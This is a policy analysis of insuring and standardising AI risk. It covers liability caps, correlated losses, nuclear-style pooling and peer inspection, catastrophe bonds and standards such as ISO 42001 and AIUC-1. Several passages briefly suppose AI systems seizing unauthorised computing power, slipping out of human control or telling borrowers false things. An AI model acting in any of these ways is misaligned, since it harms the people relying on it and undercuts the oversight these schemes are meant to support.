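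Laboratories also use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers use similar terms. Suppose an online lender pays OpenAI $200,000 a year for the model behind its agent, and the model's mistakes cost the lender $5 million in claims from borrowers. The lender can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. If its own insurance excludes generative AI, it must pay the other $4.8 million itself.

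The cap gives the developer less reason to fix the model, although the developer can usually fix it more easily than any customer can. This effect is limited because the largest developers promise to protect business customers against copyright and similar claims, and because the cap does not bind people who never signed the contract. An injured borrower, for example, could still try to sue OpenAI directly.

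### Retreat or a market in the making

Allen, writing for CSIS in September 2026, argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the United States and are "regulating by withdrawal". In earlier industries, insurers told customers which safeguards would qualify them for cover, but with AI a growing number are securing the right to refuse cover at any price. Fathom sponsored the paper and developed the idea behind one of its main recommendations, licensed private verifiers.

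The paper compares AI with Iranian oil, whose exports the United States and its allies cut in 2012 by denying tankers insurance. This worked because most large oil ports turn away ships without it. Most businesses that use AI face no such rule and can carry on without cover unless a customer, a lender or a law requires it. Rosanes cites a survey of American contractors in which the share reporting a measurable business effect from AI rose from 17 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026, while the exclusions were spreading. Many of the contractors may not have known that their policies could change, so the survey doesn't prove that exclusions are harmless to adoption.

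Withdrawing cover for AI risks works poorly as regulation. Losing cover may make a wealthy company more careful, but it gives a firm with few assets much less reason to change. A blanket exclusion also applies equally to firms that test their chatbots every week and firms that have never tested them.

In a May 2026 essay, Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because silent cover already pays for many AI losses and affirmative cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They also want courts and insurers to treat different kinds of AI loss separately, so that difficulties with copyright, for example, do not prevent anyone from insuring bodily injury.

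Each new exclusion removes some of the silent cover that Sharkey and Abraham rely on when they predict that businesses will be able to buy insurance. CSIS concedes that new products from AIUC, CFC and others support their prediction, but replies that its own proposals would mostly produce better information, and that without them the market could take years or even decades longer to mature. Sharkey and Abraham are probably right about ordinary losses at businesses that use AI, where claims are modest and insurers can learn from them. Their case is weaker for the laboratories, whose worst accidents no existing policy could cover. They also don't predict whether insurance will make businesses safer, and cyber insurance grew without making its customers much safer.

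The law could change what insurers will cover. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability, which makes a business pay whether or not it was careless, could raise the cost of insurance so much that it hurts the people the rule is meant to protect. This is a problem for Trout's proposal to make developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, although his version would apply to far fewer accidents.

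China's government is using insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. In March 2026 four state agencies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. According to CSIS, the guidelines call for a national system of reserves against losses and for pilots in three regions. PICC, a large state-controlled insurer, had already begun selling cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed intellectual property or damaged someone's reputation. Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44 per cent in 2025, compared with 7.4 per cent for the whole industry. That growth came before the guidelines and includes much besides AI. If officials press insurers to expand cover without pricing each customer's risk, the result could resemble Michigan's old fund for fuel tanks, which charged a flat price.

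## Losses too large or too correlated for ordinary insurance

An insurer with a thousand unrelated customers can predict its total claims fairly well, even though it can't predict which customers will claim. It loses this advantage when one cause can strike many customers at once. Insurers call the resulting losses correlated. AI makes such losses likely because thousands of businesses may run on the same model.

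Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance in any year of a $10 million loss. It can expect to pay $100 million a year, whether or not the losses are correlated. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of its total claims is about $31 million, and $190 million would cover the claims in 99.5 per cent of years.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and only a fault in that model can cause a loss. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The standard deviation of its annual payout is about $995 million, and it needs the full $10 billion to be equally safe.

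If investors want a return of 8 per cent a year on the money they put at risk, the insurer with independent losses has to charge about $107,000 per policy, of which $100,000 pays for expected claims. The insurer exposed to the shared fault has to charge about $892,000, which few customers would pay for $10 million of cover.

Most real risks are somewhere between these extremes. If each of n policies has a standard deviation of s, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

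s√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

In the example, s is $0.995 million. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation of total claims to about $316 million, ten times the figure for independent losses. At that correlation, selling more policies barely helps. Doubling the number to 2,000 reduces the standard deviation only from 316 to 315 per cent of expected claims, compared with a fall from 31 to 22 per cent if losses are independent.

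An insurer can limit how many of its customers use any one model, and reinsurers can balance AI against unrelated risks such as hurricanes. But businesses have only a few leading models to choose from, and some accidents would be too large for ordinary insurance even if they happened alone. Trout and colleagues put weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI in this category, and say that covering them would require purpose-built arrangements. The usual precedent for such arrangements is nuclear power.

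### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

In the 1950s the threat of enormous claims discouraged American companies from building reactors. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry owes the public for an accident and ensures that money is available up to the limit. The table gives the current layers of coverage, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

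| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| A 5 per cent surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that the other layers may not be enough | $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Nobody automatically | Congress decides |

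The total is about $16.3 billion. Owners pay retrospective premiums only after an accident that costs more than $500 million, so most of this money is pledged but not yet collected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), an owner owes at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The second layer could therefore take more than six years to pay out in full.

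For large reactors, the government has not promised to pay anything above the industry's limit. The Act sets out how Congress would consider further compensation, but not where the money would come from. Damage could far exceed the limit. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that it makes compensation for victims more certain, and perhaps faster, than ordinary lawsuits would.

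The Act simplifies claims by directing all liability to the reactor's operator, even if a supplier caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences. Unlike the recent AI exclusions, the nuclear exclusions in ordinary American property and liability policies leave victims with another source of money.

The arrangement worked fairly well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend, which some did. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available, though the last lawsuits did not end until 2003. No American accident has yet needed money from the second layer.

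The second layer also gives reactor owners an unusual reason to watch each other. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor, no matter whose reactor had the accident. For this part of the bill, each owner saves as much by preventing an accident at another owner's reactor as by preventing one at its own.

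### Engineers, peer ratings and the property insurer

Nuclear insurers' engineers inspect the plants, but the premium changes that follow give owners only a modest incentive. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of liability cover, so even the largest change, about 40 per cent, is worth about $440,000. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns more than that in half a day, so the premium change alone would not persuade an owner to shut it down for a week of repairs.

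The stronger pressure comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in December 1979. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island had just told nuclear companies to set and police their own standards, as well as obeying the government's. INPO has no legal authority over the companies, as Congress's auditors at the GAO noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991).

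*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), from the government commission on the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, gives the best description of the inspections. Every two years, about 20 inspectors spent two weeks at each plant. Some were permanent staff, and others were on loan from competing companies and took what they learned back to their own plants. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies, studied maintenance and training, and graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

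Once a year INPO's president gathered the industry's chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant serious operating problems and led to a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes one executive as saying "we sink or swim together" to explain why they were willing to confront each other.

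Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, covers plants against damage to their own property and charges less for those with good INPO grades. It requires plants to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, and no company has tried to prove the latter. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, and only this mutual sells it. INPO membership is officially voluntary, but a company that left might lose the insurance it needs to operate.

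### What the inspections achieved and missed

The oil spill commission reported that by 2010 automatic emergency shutdowns were much rarer than in the 1980s, and radiation and accident rates had fallen to about a sixth of their former level. In its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO reports that at the end of 2024 the typical plant was available to produce more than 93 per cent of its potential output, and radiation doses and accident rates were close to their lowest ever. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years, and INPO concedes that it is struggling to halve serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

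These figures don't separate INPO's effect from that of government regulation, which also became stricter after Three Mile Island. There was no group of similar plants outside INPO for comparison. Companies also had a financial incentive to improve, because a plant that rarely breaks down sells more electricity. But INPO did persuade several companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

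INPO's best-known success was slow and depended on a regulator. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to close in 1987. An industry panel assembled by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. After that, other companies took INPO's warnings more seriously.

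Davis-Besse, in Ohio, was a clearer failure. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. Neither INPO's evaluations nor the government's inspections had caught the damage, which had developed over years. The owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC. In 2003 INPO began sending specialists to look for this kind of corrosion at other plants.

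INPO keeps its grades secret so that employees will speak frankly, so people living near a plant can't see how it was graded. Some critics also think INPO does too much. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls it a monopoly obsessed with paperwork and controlled by the big utilities, with no reason to weigh the benefit of a precaution against its cost. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are now reluctant to join. If they stay out, the industry will depend on the safety of companies it can't inspect.

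### Compulsory insurance and a mutual for AI developers

Voluntary insurance gives AI developers little reason to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million is less than 2 per cent of what the nuclear industry can raise for one accident. Trout therefore proposes a law that would make the few largest developers insure against catastrophes but leave routine losses to the ordinary market. The law would bar them from meeting the requirement with captive insurers that take on no outside risk. He thinks one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, should cover them all, because competing insurers might lower their standards to win customers.

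The mandate is narrow because a law covering every business that uses AI would create many insurance policies but do little about the accidental harm to third parties that markets neglect.

Critics could object that nobody knows how to price such policies, that a large insurer would become a powerful lobby, and that lawmakers might treat insurance as a reason not to regulate. The last two objections are serious. Pricing matters less if the insurer's main job is to refuse cover to developers without adequate safeguards, but the mandate also has to set a high enough coverage limit.

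*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. The paper argues that courts are too slow to do this work, and that most lawsuits end in settlements between lawyers instead of expert investigations. All three authors work for AIUC.

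A mutual of five developers would do little to spread risk. If each promised $4 billion after an accident, one catastrophe could use up the whole $20 billion, and developers that trained their models in similar ways might share the same weakness. The mutual would be more useful for putting pressure on its members. Each would have to pay a fifth of the cost of any accident, compared with one ninety-fifth for a reactor owner, so each would have good reason to inspect the others.

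But AI developers compete with each other. A developer might oppose a competitor's release because it was dangerous or because it was better, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Sharing technical details could reveal trade secrets, and agreeing to delay products could break competition law. American power companies had less to fear from each other when they founded INPO, because they mostly served separate regions.

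Competitors can form a mutual. Shipowners have insured each other through mutual clubs since 1855, and many of the largest American law firms own mutuals too. The nuclear operators in INPO also kept sharing information after some of them began competing to sell electricity. However, a safer reactor usually runs for more of the year, whereas an AI developer loses sales by holding back a powerful model.

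The mutual would also have to stay out of politics. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, but the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil drilling while also lobbying for oil companies. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning rules that almost every company could already meet.

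Developers could start a mutual insurer under existing insurance law, but a member could leave as soon as the mutual opposed one of the member's releases. Trout thinks the right kind of insurer is unlikely to appear without a mandate. Under a mandate, a developer that left would have to find equivalent cover or stop operating.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related argument for compulsory liability insurance. Insurers that had to pay for AI accidents would have the same reason to want honest tests as the car insurers that fund crash ratings.

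### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes a law that would make frontier developers help pay for each other's catastrophes. If a developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would pay the rest in proportion to how risky they were. The proposal is based on the American system for failed insurers, in which the surviving insurers in a state help pay a failed insurer's claims.

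Suppose a developer causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $40 billion. Four other developers must cover the remaining $60 billion. If a formula assigns them 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the industry's remaining risk, they pay $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion. The prospect of such bills would give developers reason to monitor each other, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer. Victims would also be more likely to receive the money they are owed.

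Friedman suggests basing the shares on factors such as computing power and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but they reflect a developer's size better than its carelessness. A large developer could spend heavily on safety without reducing its share, unless the formula also gave credit for audited safeguards.

The proposal does the least to change the incentives of the developer most likely to cause an accident. That developer would lose its $40 billion with or without the new law, so only pressure from its rivals could make it more careful. But the law would not by itself let those rivals inspect the developer's models or stop a release. Reactor owners have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for this, and their payments are capped at $166 million per reactor. Without a similar cap on what AI developers pay, an accident caused by one reckless developer could bankrupt several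 careful ones.

Friedman does not present shared liability as a complete solution, and says it could operate on top of insurance. It would probably work best that way, with a mutual providing the inspectors. A statute would have to specify which developers share liability and what counts as a catastrophe, and it could be hard to enforce against a developer with no assets in the country.

### Catastrophe bonds

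Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. Reti and Weil (2026) propose the same for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article in the online publication AI Frontiers. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return, called a coupon. They would get their money back when the bond expired unless a defined disaster had occurred, in which case the money would go towards the damage.

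The money is set aside in advance, which is an advantage over a retrospective premium from a developer that might be bankrupt. But Reti and Weil expect it to be expensive. They guess that investors would lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year and would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking the risk. The yearly cost is then

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the sum insured. A reactor owner pays about 0.2 per cent for its first $500 million of liability cover. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could raise between about $350 million and $500 million in total. Reti and Weil think legal mandates and growing confidence could increase this to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even then, the bonds would provide less than a third of what the nuclear industry has promised.

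To encourage safety, each developer's coupon would depend on its score in an independent index of safety practices. The incentive would be small at first. On a $100 million bond, reducing the coupon from 14 to 10 per cent would save $4 million a year, less than the cost of delaying a major model.

The payout trigger is difficult to design. Waiting for a court to award damages could take years, as it did after Three Mile Island. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of computing power, would allow faster payment, but it might happen without causing much harm or fail to happen in a real disaster. Paying when AI losses across the industry pass a set total avoids arguments over which developer was responsible, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

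Bonds that cover AI disasters also suit investors less well than bonds that cover hurricanes, because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. An AI disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably make AI shares fall too, so investors who held both would lose on both. Reti and Weil answer that investors could also bet against technology shares. That might protect some hedge funds, but someone else would have to take the other side of the bet. Developers could issue these bonds without a new statute, but only a legal requirement could make the least careful developers do so.

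### A temporary government guarantee

Trout and colleagues also list government backstops, in which the state agrees to pay part of a loss that private insurers can't bear. The Price-Anderson Act began with one in 1957, when insurers could offer only $60 million per accident and the government promised another $500 million. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, and as more reactors opened, these payments replaced the government's share, which had ended for large reactors by 1982. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the government still covers losses beyond the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

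An AI backstop could follow the same stages. Developers might start with $5 billion of insurance and pooled promises to pay, and the government might cover the next $45 billion. Every extra billion that developers raised would reduce the government's share by a billion. Without such a schedule, developers would have little reason to replace a cheap public guarantee with expensive private cover. The United States created its backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002 as a temporary measure and has renewed it several times.

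A government guarantee also creates moral hazard, which the government could reduce by charging riskier developers higher fees and covering only those that pass inspections. If the government would rescue victims or the industry anyway, agreeing on the terms in advance is better than improvising after a disaster. Otherwise, the guarantee would be a new subsidy. Only legislation could commit public money on this scale.

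### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Like reactor owners, frontier AI developers are few enough that an insurer or a group of peers could inspect them all. There are fewer of them than INPO's 22 members. The comparison works much less well for the businesses that use their models. The United States has 94 operating reactors, and running one requires a licence, whereas a single AI model may have millions of users. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, nobody can monitor or withdraw every copy.

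The causes of AI losses are also harder to trace than those of nuclear accidents. A reactor accident happens at a known place, and instruments can measure the release, yet the litigation over Three Mile Island still took 24 years. If a criminal group caused a blackout after using two companies' models, a downloaded third model and its own expertise, a court would have to decide how much each contributed and whether the group could have succeeded without AI. Responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in was easier to assign, but only because OpenAI disclosed whose agents were involved.

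Making developers liable for all catastrophes, as nuclear law does with operators, would avoid some of these arguments. Claimants would still have to prove that AI caused the harm, and deployers could have less reason to be careful. A reactor's operator controls the plant every day, while an AI developer may have little control over what a customer connects to its model.

Nuclear companies wanted limited liability before they would build reactors, and they accepted insurance requirements and tougher liability rules in return. AI developers are already building and selling their products without such a limit. Lawmakers who offered them one now would give up something valuable, unless they got much stronger safety requirements in exchange.

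### Damage that nobody could repay

The nuclear industry's $16.3 billion would cover about a thousandth of the estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States. A disaster several times worse than Covid-19 could bankrupt insurers, developers and investors in catastrophe bonds at the same time. A government could print money, but that would not replace lost hospitals, power stations or workers.

In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites, the median respondent gave AI a 5 per cent chance of causing an extinction-level event. Such answers are guesses, but even if insurers could calculate a premium from them, a payout could not compensate the dead, and hardly anyone would be left to claim it.

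Reti and Weil say their bonds would also make extinction-level accidents less likely. That could be true if the safeguards that prevent a $500 million accident also prevent the worst ones. Better protection against model theft might do both. But a developer saves nothing on its coupon by preventing a disaster too large for the bond to cover, unless the safety index includes that danger. The insurer, the index or the law has to require safeguards against such disasters before the developer releases the model.

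## How technical standards work and become binding

An insurer or a law that requires safeguards needs a written description of them that an outsider can check, and technical standards provide one. Private bodies write most standards as voluntary documents, but customers, insurers, courts and legislatures can later make them hard to avoid.

### How a committee makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one from each member country. Proposals for new standards usually come through these bodies. If enough countries approve a proposal and offer experts, a committee drafts the text and works towards consensus. ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial point, so not everyone has to agree. The national bodies then comment on the draft and vote.

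A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 30 countries vote and 22 approve, the draft fails, because the 8 votes against it are almost 27 per cent of the total. A committee therefore has reason to remove any requirement that a large minority dislikes, and strict requirements are the most likely to attract opposition.

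A European standard takes an average of six years to develop, and the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If the recent pace continued, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would double 12 times in those four years. ISO normally reviews a published standard about every five years.

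The experts' employers usually pay for their time, so organisations with money can send more of them. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, studied the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. The committee doesn't publish its members' affiliations, so the group searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society organisations.

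A large company can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert remembered an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who turned out to have the same line manager.

The European Commission gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Neither count is reliable, because the LinkedIn count leaves out people who don't list their committee work there and the questionnaire leaves out anyone who didn't answer. Some of the "independents" may also be consultants.

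The Commission defends industry's role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. That is a good reason to have engineers decide how to test a hiring system for bias, but how much bias to allow is a different question, and many of the people deciding it work for companies that will have to comply. Companies also gain from having text ready. Kris Shrishak, who long took part in standard-setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page, so a company can offer its internal policy as the first draft.

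### Checking a process or a result

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should run its work. An auditor applying one to a carmaker would ask who is responsible for the brakes, how often the company tests them and what it does about failures. A performance standard sets a result the product must achieve, such as stopping from 100 kilometres an hour within 40 metres. A carmaker could meet the management-system standard and still sell a car that needs 50 metres to stop.

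Management-system standards appeal to committees because they suit many kinds of organisation and go out of date slowly. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European AI committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. He also conceded that a focus on process makes outcomes harder to enforce.

Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks for AI agents: ISO/IEC 42001, which Microsoft accepts from its suppliers; the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); STAR for AI from the Cloud Security Alliance; and AIUC-1.

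| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | ISO, a private body | NIST, a US government agency | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | AIUC, a company that sells AI insurance |
| First issued | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Revision | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | Every quarter |
| Certificate available | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
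| Technical detail | Little | Moderate, as suggestions | A lot, mainly on cybersecurity | A lot, mainly on AI agents |
| Test scores the system must reach | None | None | None | Yes, with quarterly tests |

The differences are clearest for a single hazard. Suppose the online lender's agent falsely tells borrowers that they can skip a payment without penalty. ISO 42001 requires the lender to define and document how it checks that its system works, but it lets the lender choose the method and has no rule about false statements. NIST's framework, in its supplement on generative AI, identifies the problem as "confabulation" and recommends ways to measure and reduce it, but the lender is free to ignore these recommendations. STAR for AI has a general control for checking a system's outputs and refers companies to other resources for the details.

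AIUC-1 goes much further, calling for specific safeguards that include filters that compare an answer with the documents it should be based on, and citations the customer can follow. The agent must also pass an outside test before the lender gets its certificate.

AIUC-1 would give the lender's customers the best evidence on this hazard, but it is also the most burdensome of the four standards, and its requirements keep changing. The comparison's lead author works for AIUC, which sells insurance tied to AIUC-1. But Trout and colleagues say they used only the published text of each standard, and contributors from outside AIUC reviewed the section for fairness.

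The certificates also differ in scope, since AIUC-1 covers a particular agent and ISO 42001 covers the management around it. A buyer relying on AIUC-1 therefore needs to check that the tests used the same model and tools as the product on sale. A company could reasonably want both certificates, and the largest certifiers sell both kinds of service. BSI, the British standards body, offers an *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that combines adversarial tests of an agent with an audit.

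### The record of older management standards

ISO 42001 is too new for anyone to know whether certified companies cause less harm. But researchers have spent decades studying two standards in the same family, ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. Matching cannot rule out that well-run companies are more likely to seek certification.

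Studies of ISO 14001 have found mixed results. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American industrial facilities in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and found that certified ones complied better with air pollution law. Their companion paper found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more. Philippe Barla (2007) followed 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec and found no consistent improvement across the pollutants he measured.

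Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann offer a plausible explanation in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011). Among facilities certified to ISO 14001, some built the standard into their daily work, while others mostly kept the paperwork ready for the auditor. The first group had better environmental performance.

An AI company that means to be careful may find ISO 42001 useful. A customer learns less from the certificate, because a careless company can get the same one. Shrishak makes this point about bias, arguing that a company can complete every step a standard prescribes for finding and correcting bias in a dataset and still sell a system that discriminates.

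### How a voluntary standard gains force

Purchase contracts such as Microsoft's are the quickest way to make a standard binding, and governments are large buyers too. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part early in NIST's work on AI agents, before the resulting standards affect procurement requirements and financial supervisors' decisions.

Insurers can make certification part of a policy's terms, as cyber insurers already do with ISO 27001, an information security standard. If a customer says it is certified but its certificate lapsed before hackers broke in, the insurer may dispute the claim. A certified company therefore has reason to keep meeting the standard between audits, provided it believes the insurer will check.

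A widely accepted standard also makes negligence rulings easier to predict. This matters to insurers because one ruling can raise the level of care that judges expect from thousands of their customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that American courts rarely mention ISO 27001 when they decide whether a company's cybersecurity was reasonable. The courts refer mostly to NIST's cybersecurity framework, apparently because it is free and comes from the government. NIST's AI framework will probably also matter more in court than ISO 42001, even though companies cannot be certified against the NIST framework.

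In court, the records behind a certificate may be more useful than the certificate. If the lender tested its agent every month and fixed the errors it found, its lawyers can use the records to prove it. The same records would help a borrower's lawyers if the lender found an error and did nothing.

Legislatures can give a standard more weight by offering legal protection to companies that follow it. A 2025 Texas law protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, as long as the company substantially follows NIST's supplement on generative AI or a similar recognised framework. But if lawmakers chose a weak standard, or one that its issuer updates slowly, companies would have little reason to do more than it requires.

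### Underwriters Laboratories and the fire codes

American fire safety went through all these stages. Insurers worried that the electric wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair would start fires, so they hired a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it. The following year he used insurers' money to open a laboratory in Chicago, which became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

UL wrote safety standards for electrical products, tested products against them and put its mark on those that passed. No law required the mark. But insurers came to use it to decide whether they could cover a risk, and retailers and wholesale buyers wanted it too, so a manufacturer without it had trouble selling. UL still does this work, though insurers no longer fund it.

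Insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Sprinkler installers around Boston had been using nine different sets of rules for the size and spacing of pipes, which made it hard to know whether a system would work. The association began with common rules for sprinklers and now publishes model codes for buildings, including the National Electrical Code.

A model code has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it. CSIS notes that governments almost always do, because insurers grade each community on how rigorously it enforces the codes and set prices accordingly. The electrical and building codes require certain products to be certified by an approved organisation such as UL, so whether a builder may legally install a sprinkler can depend on a private laboratory's test.

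The arc-fault circuit interrupter shows how this works. Damaged wiring can produce sparks that start a fire without drawing enough current to trip an ordinary circuit breaker. The interrupter detects the sparks and cuts the power. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in late 1996, and the National Electrical Code began requiring the device in its 1999 edition. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires.

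Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27 per cent, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Trout and colleagues present this as evidence that standards save lives, and the devices very probably prevented some fires. But if each device prevents half of the electrical fires in a home, more than half of American homes would have needed full protection to produce the whole fall, and far fewer had it because the code mostly applies to new construction. Fires of every kind were also becoming less common in American homes.

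AI standards are at an earlier stage, and agents are harder to certify than electrical products. UL can test a few toasters and expect the rest of the production line to behave the same way for years, but a developer may change an agent's model a week after the test. The process is also slow. Getting from UL's first investigation to the electrical code took about four years, which was quick for standards work.

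### Europe's unfinished standards

The European Union has tried to link standards to law in advance. Its AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but states many of them in general terms. For instance, it requires a provider to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level without defining that level. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details.

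The European Commission requests the standards from two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee of experts from national delegations drafts them. The Commission then checks each text and, if it approves, cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Regulators must then presume that a company following this "harmonised standard" complies with the matching parts of the law. A company may prove its compliance some other way, but it then has to persuade regulators without that presumption, so most will follow the standard. EU governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after it is cited.

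The EU has used harmonised standards for toys and medical devices since the 1980s. With the AI Act, it is using them for the first time to protect fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure how easily a toy catches fire, but there is no comparable test for whether a hiring system treats people fairly.

The committee has missed two deadlines. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, wanted them by April 2025, and then extended the deadline to August 2025. Lawmakers gave the delay as one reason for postponing rules they had already passed. The requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028.

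CEN and CENELEC responded with emergency measures. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the two bodies stopped registering proposals unrelated to the Commission's request. In October they asked the committee to hand unfinished drafts to small groups of experts who were already active. They also agreed to publish a draft without the usual final vote if national bodies approved it at the earlier consultation stage, the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When they skip the vote, the committee leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a standard could be published with a serious fault that a trade union had correctly identified.

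The first result was EN 18286, on managing the quality of AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it was adopted in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in preparation. By October, EN 18286 was the only one that gave companies a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

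Europe wrote EN 18286 even though another management-system standard, ISO 42001, already existed. The Commission had considered ISO 42001 and found it unsuitable, mainly because "risk" means different things in ISO 42001 and the AI Act. The AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights, while a company's management system can concentrate on risks to the company. For example, a hiring tool that rejects qualified women may pose little risk to the company if none of them ever finds out.

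A companion standard on risk management will cover the central question of how much risk is acceptable. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for this but does not specify the levels, according to a summary by DIN, the German standards body. Lawmakers left the standards committee to define "acceptable", and the draft passes that decision to each company, whose choice stands unless a regulator or court later rejects it. Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance.

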